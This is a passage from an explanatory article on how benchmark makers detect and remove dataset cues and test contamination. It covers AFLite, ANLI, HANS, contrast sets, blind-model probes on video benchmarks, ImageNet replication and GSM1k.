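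However, RoBERTa reached 79.1% only after training on the removed questions as well. It did no better than chance when trained on just the 9,248 filtered questions, but reached 74.7% with about 10,000 questions from the larger training set. RoBERTa seems to learn something from the removed questions that helps on the filtered test, which could be common sense or cues that AFLite missed. Alternatively, training on the harder questions may have failed.

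Scores rose again within a few years. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports 91.2% for a system called UNICORN, "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning", and says that many of the filtered questions don't meet the original criteria. For instance, AFLite often removed one twin and kept the other, so the words they shared no longer appeared equally often with both answers. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports 87.5% for GPT-4. Because GPT-4 was given only a few examples, cues specific to WinoGrande are less likely to explain its score, unless its training data included the questions.

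### What AFLite did to SNLI

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta et al., 2020) applied AFLite to existing benchmarks. For SNLI, AFLite used embeddings from a RoBERTa model trained on a random 10% of the data and removed up to 10,000 items per round. It cut the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000 and also filtered the evaluation items.

| | Full SNLI | Random training set of 92,000 | After AFLite |
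|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The hypothesis-only score fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, which suggests that AFLite removed many cues in the hypotheses. It is hard to say how far above chance 48.5% is, because the filtered data contain many more neutral items than contradictions, so a model that always answers "neutral" would score more than 33%.

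Repeating the procedure matters because removing some items changes which others are predictable. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of items in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa still scored 72.1%. On MNLI, the full procedure lowered RoBERTa's score from over 90% to 66.2%.

They also tested whether filtered data are better for training. They trained one RoBERTa model on all of SNLI and another on a filtered third of it, then trained both further on ANLI. The second model scored higher on all three rounds of ANLI (65.1% against 58.5%, 49.1% against 48.3%, and 52.8% against 50.1%). Only the first gap is large, and each score comes from one training run.

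### Collecting items against a model

In each of ANLI's three rounds, a crowdworker received a passage and a label, such as contradiction, and wrote a hypothesis to fit. The current model then predicted the label, and the worker saw the probability it gave each possible label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in the later rounds.

If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third broke any tie. Nie and colleagues discarded the item if the label was still in dispute. The test sets contain only confirmed model errors. The training sets also include items that the model got right, whose labels nobody checked.

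| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT | Several RoBERTa models, also trained on round 1 | Several RoBERTa models, also trained on rounds 1 and 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others |
| Average number of attempts | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Model errors before checking | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Model errors after checking | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
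| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Some workers wrote only test items, so that models couldn't score higher by learning those workers' habits. The three models trained on all rounds scored 3 to 5 points lower on these items than on the whole test set, though Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible.

The rounds also differ in the kinds of inference they require. An expert tagged 500 items per round and found that the share involving standard inferences, such as negation or cause and effect, rose from 18% in round 1 to 27% in round 3. A model's scores on two rounds therefore don't measure quite the same mix of skills.

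### Why a lower score is ambiguous

RoBERTa's score on SNLI fell by 30 points after filtering. The smaller training set can explain about 4 of them, since training on a random set of the same size lowered the score to 88.3%. Not all of the remaining 26 points can count as evidence of lost cues, for three reasons.

Some of the removed items were easy but valid. In one, the premise describes a little girl with a hat, and the hypothesis is "The girl is wearing a hat". This inference is part of the intended task, and any competent reader gets it right. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove such items along with those that contain cues.

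Wrong labels also tend to survive a filter. Classifiers trained on mostly correct labels predict the right answer to a mislabelled item, but this counts as an error, so the item looks hard and the filter keeps it. If 2% of a dataset's labels are wrong and a filter keeps a sixth of the items, including all the mislabelled ones, the share of wrong labels rises to 12%.

Le Bras and colleagues measured human accuracy on filtered SNLI by how well individual annotators' labels matched the official ones, and it fell by 10 points. Either disputed labels or harder items would produce such a drop, and the researchers didn't count the wrong labels.

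In a test on artificial data, AFLite removed most of the items whose labels the researchers had deliberately flipped. But it removes an item only if its classifiers predict the official label, so the cues in that test must have agreed with the flipped labels. Annotators' careless mistakes usually come with no such cue, so AFLite is less likely to remove them.

In ANLI, checkers failed to confirm 38% of the apparent model errors in round 1 and 51% in each later round. As models improve, more of their apparent errors are really the writers' errors, so a benchmark maker who selects hard items without rechecking the labels will end up with a larger share of wrong labels each time.

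Finally, selecting examples that fool a particular model puts that model at a disadvantage on the resulting benchmark. The RoBERTa models that writers had to fool in round 2 scored 19.3% on that round's test set, while a BERT trained on much the same data scored 32.6%. In round 3, the scores were 20.4% and 33.4%. On MNLI, by contrast, RoBERTa scores about 5 points higher than BERT.

Filtered SNLI shows the same effect. RoBERTa beat BERT by 9.6 points on the version AFLite filtered with BERT's embeddings, but by only 5.6 points on the version filtered with RoBERTa's.

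Phang, Chen and colleagues repeated this kind of filtering with 18 different models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). Filtering with stronger models lowered scores more. In smaller experiments on ANLI and AdversarialQA, a reading test whose questions people wrote to fool a model, scores fell disproportionately for the model used to collect the examples. A fair ranking should therefore leave out the model used to select the examples, and preferably its close relatives.

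### Different rather than better

Bowman and Dahl argue that adversarial selection gives researchers a bad incentive, since a new model can top the ranking just by making different mistakes from the model used to select the examples.

Suppose model A gets 100 of 1,000 candidate items wrong, and those 100 items become the test. Model B also gets 100 of the 1,000 wrong, but only 30 of these are in the test, so it scores 70%. Model C gets only 60 wrong, but all of them are in the test, so it scores 40%. C is more accurate than B on the full set of candidates, 94% against 90%, but scores 30 points lower on the test. According to Bowman and Dahl, developers could exploit this, for example by avoiding the text that an older model like A trained on.

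They also object that selection removes skills from the test. If the selecting model handles negation well, few items with negation will remain, although any full test of language understanding should include them.

Instead, they want benchmark makers to keep ordinary test sets and improve them. The items should cover the full range of the task without cues that allow near-human scores, the labels should be reliable, the set should be large enough to detect real differences, and it should not reward models for harmful social biases. Making the set large enough becomes more expensive as models improve, because detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They estimate that 500,000 NLI items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

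Nie and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. Their method works with any model, so writers could try to fool a group of very different models instead of one. This should reduce the advantage a model gets merely from differing from those the writers tried to fool, though ANLI's own groups contained only RoBERTa models, and BERT still scored higher than they did. They also point out that benchmark makers can always collect a new round once scores get too high. But a new round selects examples that the newest model gets wrong, so it brings back the incentive that Bowman and Dahl describe.

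The best evidence in "Adversarial NLI" comes from training. Replacing part of the SNLI and MNLI training data with an equal number of ANLI items raised RoBERTa's score on ANLI's first round from 48.0% to 73.3%, while its SNLI score stayed at about 93%. Adversarially collected items can thus be good training material even if they make an unfair test.

Phang and colleagues found that using a model to select examples lowers that model's score the most, which largely supports the objection. Bowman co-authored the paper, so this is not an independent test. Bowman and Dahl still see a place for occasional adversarial competitions, which would measure how hard it is for people to fool each of several models.

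### Why makers can't balance everything

Balancing avoids the unfairness to one model, but *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too little balancing leaves spurious cues in place and too much throws away meaningful information.

Four tiny film reviews are enough to show why:

| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| good | positive |
| not good | negative |
| bad | negative |
| not bad | positive |

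Suppose each word in a sentiment benchmark appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so no single word predicts the sentiment. The pair "not good" still appears only in negative reviews. To balance pairs as well, the makers would have to label "not good" as positive half the time. If they balanced every combination up to the length of a whole review, each review would have both labels equally often, and a model could not learn to predict sentiment from the text.

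Benchmark makers can't determine from the data alone which features to balance, so they have to use judgment. Features with no bearing on the answer, such as the position or length of the correct option, are safe to balance. For negation and sentiment words, it is better to report how strongly each one predicts the answer and to test models separately on items where it predicts the wrong answer.

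AFLite has a similar limit because it removes predictable items whether or not the predictions rely on a spurious cue. It is designed to lower the best accuracy that classifiers can reach on new items using a given set of embeddings. If those embeddings came from a model that does the task perfectly, classifiers could predict every correctly labelled item, and AFLite's objective would call for removing them all.

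A filter can make the distinction if it relies on a partial-input test, such as withholding the image in a benchmark about images.

### Training a blind model on the test set

The blind score is the score of a model that doesn't see the image or video a question asks about. Makers of image benchmarks have used blind tests for years. MMStar's makers, for example, excluded questions that language models could answer without the image, then reviewed the rest by hand.

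Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue that an ordinary blind test, like other tests that only prompt a model, doesn't reveal what the model could answer after learning a benchmark's own patterns. VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos, has many such patterns. For example, the answer to over half of its counting questions is "2".

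Most image and video benchmarks have no training set, so Brown and colleagues train their probe on the test set itself, using cross-validation:

1. Split the test questions at random into five equal parts.
2. Train a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and official answers of four parts.
3. Score it on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until each part has had its turn, so that every question gets a score from a model that didn't train on it.
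5. Average the scores, and subtract the score of the same model without this training (its zero-shot score).

A multiple-choice question's score is the probability the model gives to the correct option. On questions with a numerical answer, close answers get partial credit. Running the whole procedure on VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions took 36 minutes on one processor.

| Benchmark | Content | Zero-shot | After training | Gain |
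|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Spatial questions about videos | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | Counting, position, depth and distance in images | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | Questions chosen to require the image | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | General questions about videos | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | Questions that demand subject knowledge | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding.)

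VSI-Bench and CV-Bench have the largest gains, and both use questions generated from templates. In CV-Bench's depth questions, for instance, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one. The model can learn such patterns from four parts of the test and apply them to the fifth.

MMMU has a different weakness. Training added nothing, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image, probably by using knowledge it already had. Rewriting templates would not fix this. The makers would need questions whose answers depend on the image.

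A zero-shot blind test can miss cues that training reveals, as a comparison with MMStar shows. Without training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, both close to guessing. Training raised its MMStar score by 5.4 points and its VSI-Bench score by 13.6. From the zero-shot test alone, the two benchmarks would have seemed about equally free of cues.

The smaller gains should be read with some caution. MMMU's gain is −0.7 when the score uses probabilities but +5.4 when it counts correct choices. CV-Bench's gain varied from about 13 to 18 points between repeated runs. One question about a room can also help a model answer others about the same room, so Brown and colleagues repeated the VSI-Bench test with all questions about a room in the same part of the data. The gain fell only slightly, to 17.0.

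### Finding the cue behind a high score

The language model shows how much a blind model can learn, but not which cues it uses. Brown and colleagues therefore also trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees, on features extracted from the questions. On VSI-Bench's object-size questions, the random forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that used common answers. Nearly all of its predictions were based on one feature, the average size of that kind of object in the training parts.

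Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so a model that guesses 90 cm without looking at the video will almost always be close. Ceiling lights average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm, so guessing the average works much less well. A benchmark designer can remove the questions about dishwashers or look for objects whose sizes vary more.

A feature can accidentally include the answer it is meant to predict, which makes a cue look stronger than it is. To check for this, Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the official answers in the part of the data that the forest is about to predict, then recomputing the features. If any of them change, the answers have leaked into the features.

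### How much of a training gain needs the video

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a video model would benefit from these cues without training on the test set. They used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other rooms, and trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Before and after this training, they tested the model with and without the video on both VSI-Bench and VSI-Bench-Debiased, a version from which they had removed many of the predictable questions.

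| | VSI-Bench, with video | VSI-Bench, blind | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
| Gain | +20.4 | +18.8 | +17.4 | +11.7 |

On the original benchmark, training raised the model's score almost as much without the video as with it, so a developer who reported only the first column could overstate how much the model's spatial understanding had improved. The gap between the scores with and without video grew by just 1.6 points, from 10.8 to 12.4. On the debiased version, it grew by 5.7 points, from 11.0 to 16.7, so more of the gain there depended on the video.

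Even on the debiased version, the gain without video is two-thirds of the gain with video. The original VSI-Bench result is poor evidence of better spatial understanding but doesn't rule it out, since the model may still have used the video when it had one.

### Comparing the filter with random removal

Brown and colleagues made the debiased version by writing separate filters for each type of question, based on answer statistics. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two widened from 12.4 to 16.7.

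Removing over half of a benchmark can change such a gap by chance, and a benchmark maker who tries several filters can easily pick one that happened to widen it. To check for this, Brown and colleagues removed a random 54% of the questions ten separate times. The gap averaged 12.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the filtered benchmark's gap of 16.7 is far larger than random removal would produce. For Cambrian-S, another video model, the filters widened the gap from 19.2 to 26.0, while random removal gave a gap of 19.4.

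MMMU shows why this control is needed. Brown and colleagues removed the 100 questions on which training had helped the blind model most, and the gap for another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, grew from 6.7 to 7.5. But 1,000 random removals of the same size gave gaps between 4.6 and 8.8, so this small improvement could be due to chance.

They also tried an automatic procedure for VSI-Bench. Like AFLite, it removes the most predictable questions in batches and retrains the probe after each batch. One version worked within each question type and removed 54% of the questions overall. It widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7, which beats random removal but not the handwritten filters. Another version removed only 19.5% of the questions, without balancing the types, and left the gap at 12.4.

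Random removal doesn't rule out every other explanation. One of the handwritten filters uses how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. If the remaining objects have unusual sizes, guessing the average works worse on them than it would in ordinary rooms, so the filter itself partly guarantees a lower blind score. The effect also depends on the model. The gap grew by more than about 2 points for only two of the seven models tested, Cambrian-S and the trained LLaVA-Video-7B, which had the highest blind scores to begin with.

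The choice of probe also affects which questions are removed. The language model picked 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal and the random forest picked 1,000, but only 68 questions were on both lists, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Replacing Qwen2-7B with another language model changed about 40% of the list of the 1,000 most suspicious questions. There is no single correct list of questions to delete, so a benchmark maker should read the flagged questions before removing them, which Brown and colleagues did not do systematically.

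### What the debiased benchmark lost

The filters removed very different shares of each question type. These are five of the ten:

| Question type | Original | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative direction, easy | 217 | 212 | 2.3% |
| Relative direction, medium | 378 | 54 | 85.7% |
| Relative direction, hard | 373 | 116 | 68.9% |
| Object size | 953 | 353 | 63.0% |
| Room size | 288 | 200 | 30.6% |

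Easy questions make up 22% of the relative-direction questions in the original benchmark and 55% in the debiased version. A model's total score can therefore differ between versions just because the mix of questions changed. Scores for individual question types are also less certain in the debiased version. An accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of plus or minus 13 points on its 54 medium questions, compared with 5 points on the original 378.

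Comparing the versions by question type avoids the first problem, and writing new questions for the depleted types would address both. Any new questions would need the same audit, since a writer can easily introduce new patterns. Filtering can also introduce them, and Brown and colleagues did not rerun their blind probe on the debiased version. They released that version for use alongside VSI-Bench, not as a replacement.

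## Checking what models do when cue and task disagree

Even if a benchmark contains a cue that is easy to learn, a particular model may not use it. When the cue and the task lead to the same answer, a correct answer doesn't show which one the model followed, so testers need items on which the two lead to different answers. Researchers get these by writing new items on which a suspected cue is wrong, editing existing items so that the correct answer changes, or collecting or altering a whole test.

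### Writing items on which the cue is wrong

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This rule gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MNLI's training set, they counted 2,158 items that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time where it applies.

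They built a test set called HANS, on which the rule is right only half the time:

1. Define the cue precisely enough to predict a model's wrong answers. They used three versions: the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, contains them as an unbroken stretch, or contains them as a complete phrase or clause.
2. For each version, write five sentence templates on which the cue is right and five on which it is wrong.
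3. Fill each template with 1,000 combinations of words, for 30,000 items in all. They chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just for being odd.
4. Score the items where the cue is right and the items where it is wrong separately.

BERT, the strongest of the four models they trained on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI itself. On HANS, where chance is 50%, it did as follows:

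| What the premise contains | Cue right | Cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All the words of the hypothesis | 95% | 16% |
| The hypothesis as an unbroken stretch | 99% | 4% |
| The hypothesis as a complete phrase or clause | 98% | 16% |

The average of the six figures is 55%, which looks like guessing. The separate scores show that BERT answered "entailment" nearly every time.

People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Crowdworkers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. But they scored 75% on the entailment items and 77% on the non-entailment items, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why BERT's errors were so one-sided.

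HANS doesn't show how BERT reached 84% on MNLI. The strict form of the cue applies to only 2,419 of MNLI's 392,702 training items (0.6%), so it can't account for much of that score. A looser form, in which the two sentences share several words, covers far more items, and Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT used it.

A published test of this kind also loses value once developers train on similar items. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 items from the same templates to the training data, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score barely moved. When they left some templates out of the added data, BERT got every passive sentence wrong where the answer was "entailment", though it had always got these right before. The added data still included passive sentences with the opposite answer, so BERT had probably learned to treat the passive as a cue for that answer.

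### Editing items one at a time

An edit can separate cue from task in two ways:

| Edit | A model doing the task | A model following the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the correct answer, keeps the cue | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer |
| Keeps the correct answer, removes or reverses the cue | Keeps its answer | Often changes its answer |

It is best to use both tests, because a model that switches its answer after any edit can pass the first when there are only two possible answers, and a model that ignores its input passes the second.

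The bicycle example is an edit of the first kind, because the new premise changes the label while the hypothesis still contains "never". A model that relies on the word "never" answers "contradiction" both times, so it gets one of the two right.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made such edits for ten language datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a group of test examples with minimal edits that change the correct answer. Under their main measure, contrast consistency, a model gets credit for a set only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly. The model that follows "never" has 50% accuracy on the bicycle pair but 0% consistency.

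These are four of their results:

| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English (which word a phrase attaches to) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

(The figures are percentages, except that DROP's first two columns give partial credit for partly correct answers.)

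The last row shows why consistency is useful. Each set in that row is a pair of sentences, and the parser got exactly one of the two right in 76% of the pairs (64.7 + 46.0 − 2 × 17.3). Since each phrase had only two reasonable attachments, the parser must usually have kept the same attachment after an edit that should have changed it.

Consistency also depends on set size. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each item right, its consistency is 81% on pairs but 53% on sets of six. BoolQ's sets average almost six items, so its 59.0 isn't comparable with the figure for IMDb. Comparing two models on the same sets avoids the problem.

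The edited items might be harder, so Gardner and colleagues tested people who hadn't written the edits on samples from four datasets. On IMDb, people scored 0.4 points lower on the edited items, while the model scored 9.6 points lower. On Quoref, a reading test about who or what a text refers to, people scored 6.8 points lower and the model 15.1. Extra difficulty could explain nearly half of the model's drop on Quoref, but hardly any of its drop on IMDb.

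The kind of edit also matters. The model scored 67.5 on DROP edits that added a reasoning step, but only 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events. In the original questions, the order of events usually matched their order in the passage, so the larger drop came from edits that broke a known cue.

Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can show that a model gets something wrong near a test item, but can't confirm that it would handle all the other possible edits. They recommend that a dataset's makers write the edits themselves without checking them against a model, because checking would tailor the test to that model's mistakes. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 would take about 17 to 50 hours.

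### Estimating how often a model does the task

A cue that is strong on an old benchmark and useless on its successor can make real progress look tiny. Suppose, in an invented example with two answer options, the cue is right on 90% of the old items and 50% of the new ones. A model does the task, always correctly, on a share k of the items and follows the cue on the rest. If the cue is right on a share r of the items, then

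accuracy = k + (1 − k) × r

This comes to 0.90 + 0.10k on the old benchmark and 0.50 + 0.50k on the new one.

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 94% | 70% | 0.4 |
| Later model | 96% | 80% | 0.6 |

The later model does the task on 50% more items than the earlier one, but its score on the old benchmark rises by only two points. Someone who looked only at that score could easily dismiss the gain as noise.

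The gap between the two scores equals (1 − k) × (0.90 − 0.50), so k = 1 − gap/0.40. Gaps of 24 and 16 points give k = 0.4 and k = 0.6. This formula works even if the model makes some mistakes when it does the task, as long as it makes them equally often on both benchmarks.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The tester has found the cue and knows how often it is right on each benchmark.
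- The model either does the task or follows this cue. It doesn't guess or use another cue.
- The share k is the same on both benchmarks.
- The model is no more likely to do the task on items where the cue is wrong than on items where it is right.
- The task is equally hard on both benchmarks, and the official answers are equally reliable.

If the last assumption fails, the result can look like a shortcut. Suppose the new items are harder, so the earlier model gets only 90% of them right when it does the task. Its new score is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.50, or 66%. The gap is now 28 points, and the formula gives k = 0.3 instead of 0.4.

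We can check the simple calculation by splitting the new items by whether the cue is right. The earlier model should score 100% where the cue is right and 40% where it is wrong. If the model scores only 85% where the cue is right, it must be making other mistakes, and the calculation doesn't hold.

The old benchmark alone gives a poor estimate of k. With 1,000 items, the 94% score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, which corresponds to 0.15 in k. Wrong labels on 2% of the items would shift the estimate by nearly 0.2, as much as the whole improvement in the example. If the assumptions hold, the gap between scores on two benchmarks of 1,000 items each gives k to within about 0.08.

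An experimenter who can train the model can also plant a cue and know exactly how often it points to the correct answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, planted cues by changing the options in multiple-choice questions so that some choices were correct more often. They tested COCONUT, a method in which a model's intermediate steps are lists of numbers instead of words, and report that models trained this way relied heavily on the planted patterns. Such a test shows what a model will learn from a biased dataset, but not whether an already trained model uses a cue in an existing benchmark.

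### Collecting the same test again

The best-known evidence that benchmark gains can be real comes from image classification. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories. They took new images from the same sources as the originals and followed the original labelling instructions. Every model scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the gains carried over:

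| | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet, best model in 2018 | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| Gain | 26.4 | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-10, an early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Gain | 9.9 | 18.0 |

Across all the models, each point gained on the original test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Researchers had tuned their models on the same test images for years, and many people expected this to have inflated the scores. If later models had improved only on those images, their gains would have shrunk or vanished on new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that such tuning is an unlikely cause of the drop in accuracy on the new tests, though it might have lowered every model's accuracy there by the same few points.

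They attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images. For each candidate image, they recorded the share of crowdworkers who said that it belonged to its category. They then made three test sets from the same pool of images:

| Average share of workers who chose the image | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The matched set was harder than the original images, even though the two had similar averages (73% and 71%). This may be because as few as ten workers rated an image, so some unclear images got a high share by luck. Even a careful copy of a benchmark can therefore differ from the original in difficulty by more than ten points.

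A weaker cue alone would not produce this pattern. In the cue calculation above, the drop shrinks steadily as models improve and reaches zero for a model that scores 100% on the old test. On ImageNet, the drop stayed close to 11 points from the weakest model to the strongest, and the fitted line predicts that a model with a perfect score on the old test would score 91% on the new one.

### When a gain that carries over is evidence of learning the task

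What a carried-over gain means depends on how strong the cue is in the new items:

| What later models are better at | New items have the same cue | The cue is at chance in the new items |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Gain carries over | Gain carries over and grows |
| Following the cue | Gain carries over | Gain disappears |
| Remembering the old items | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |

The two columns need different evidence. New items collected by the original procedure usually belong in the first column. A gain that carries over to them can't come from memorised items, but it could come from a cue that both sets share. Gardner and colleagues likewise object that repeating a collection procedure will produce data with similar biases. Tests that remove a known cue come closer to the second column. Free-form grading does this for cues in the answer options, and the debiased video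 questions do it in part. A gain that remains on such a test is evidence that the model has learned the task, at least as far as that cue is concerned.

The new ImageNet images came from the same website and a similar period, and were found through similar searches, so they may well share cues with the original images, such as typical backgrounds. The results are strong evidence against memorisation of the test images, and good evidence that the models got better at classifying photographs of this kind. They don't show whether the models recognise the objects the way people do.

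### Fresh questions from the same generator

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem of shared cues with current models. The audit used CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, to make 9,866 new questions. A typical question describes which things affect which, gives some probabilities and asks whether one thing makes another more likely. GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on, got 94.7% of the new questions right, compared with 94.1% to 95.2% on the four published sets. The similar scores suggest that the model isn't repeating memorised answers, but it could still be relying on patterns that the program builds into every set.

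To test how well these patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest on features such as question length, the presence of certain words and which of two probabilities is larger. It scored 87%. They also trained four small open models on published CLADDER questions. Before training, these models scored 52% to 64% on the new questions. All four passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000.

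They then removed information that the task requires. Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points without the background or the description of what affects what. Without some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, even though nobody could have calculated the answers.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned superficial patterns from published CLADDER data. They show convincingly that a high score doesn't establish causal reasoning, but the scores on single question types don't fit their explanation very well:

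| | All questions | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 100.0% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 69.7% | 93.4% |

In the collider-bias questions, the answer depends only on whether the question contains a "not". A model that had learned CLADDER's patterns should get nearly all of these right, as the random forest does, but GPT-5.6 Sol misses 30%. The random forest does no better than chance on the counterfactual questions, so its features can't explain why both language models score above 93% there, though subtler patterns might.

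Some "superficial" features are also part of a correct solution. For example, if nothing else influences both the cause and the effect, comparing two probabilities is the right way to tell whether the cause makes the effect more likely. And a model given a question with essential information missing may fall back on what it knows about the subject, even if it would have calculated the answer from the full question.

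The audit's other main finding needs to be replicated. On CounterBench, a similar benchmark from another group, all nine results for OpenAI's models were between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%, while the random forest, trained only on CLADDER, got 79.1%. Surprisingly, GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning did as badly as GPT-3.5. The prompt, which asked for one-word answers, or the scoring may be partly responsible.

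### Shortcut, contamination, wording or a harder question

A model that scores lower on altered or newly collected items may have relied on a shortcut, but there are other explanations. They predict different results:

| Explanation | What to compare | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Items where the cue is right and items where it is wrong | Errors are concentrated where the cue is wrong, and match the cue's answer |
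| Contamination | Old items and fresh ones of equal difficulty | Only models that could have seen the old items do worse on the fresh ones |
| Sensitivity to wording | Several versions with the same meaning | Answers change although the correct answer doesn't |
| Harder questions | People's scores on both sets | People do worse too |

### Testing for contamination

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models. They wrote them to match GSM8K, including in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more new problems than GSM8K problems in 15 minutes (4.4 compared with 4.1). Two older models,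 trained only on data from before GSM8K came out in 2021, scored about the same on both sets.

Since a difference in difficulty is largely ruled out, a lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K suggests that the model was exposed to GSM8K or to very similar problems. The largest drops were 8%, and nearly all of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test items tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that they had partly memorised the test.

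A contaminated model may still be able to do the task. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved over half of the new problems. Equal scores on the two benchmarks don't rule out a shared cue, since GSM1k's writers worked from GSM8K examples.

Altering old problems takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates with names and numbers that can vary. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues had PhD students edit 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. Each problem got a simple edit, which changes the answer but not the method, and a hard edit, which makes the original method fail.

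Some of the original problems came from MATH's published training set and the rest from its test set, which helps to reveal memorisation:

| Model | Training problems, original | Training problems, simple edit | Test problems, original | Test problems, simple edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 26.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% |

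MetaMath-13B did far better on the original training problems than on anything else, and the advantage vanished when the numbers changed. A contaminated test set would produce the same pattern, although this isn't contamination because developers are allowed to train on these problems. The simple edits made almost no difference to o1-mini's performance.

### When the altered question is harder

The hard edits lowered every model's score. o1-mini fell from 94.3% on the originals to 78.5%, and GPT-4o fell from 67.0% to 39.4%. These drops don't measure reliance on shortcuts, because the editors deliberately made the problems require harder mathematics. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also describes the hard edits as making the problems more complex. Human scores on both versions would help show how much difficulty the edits added, but Huang and colleagues don't report any.

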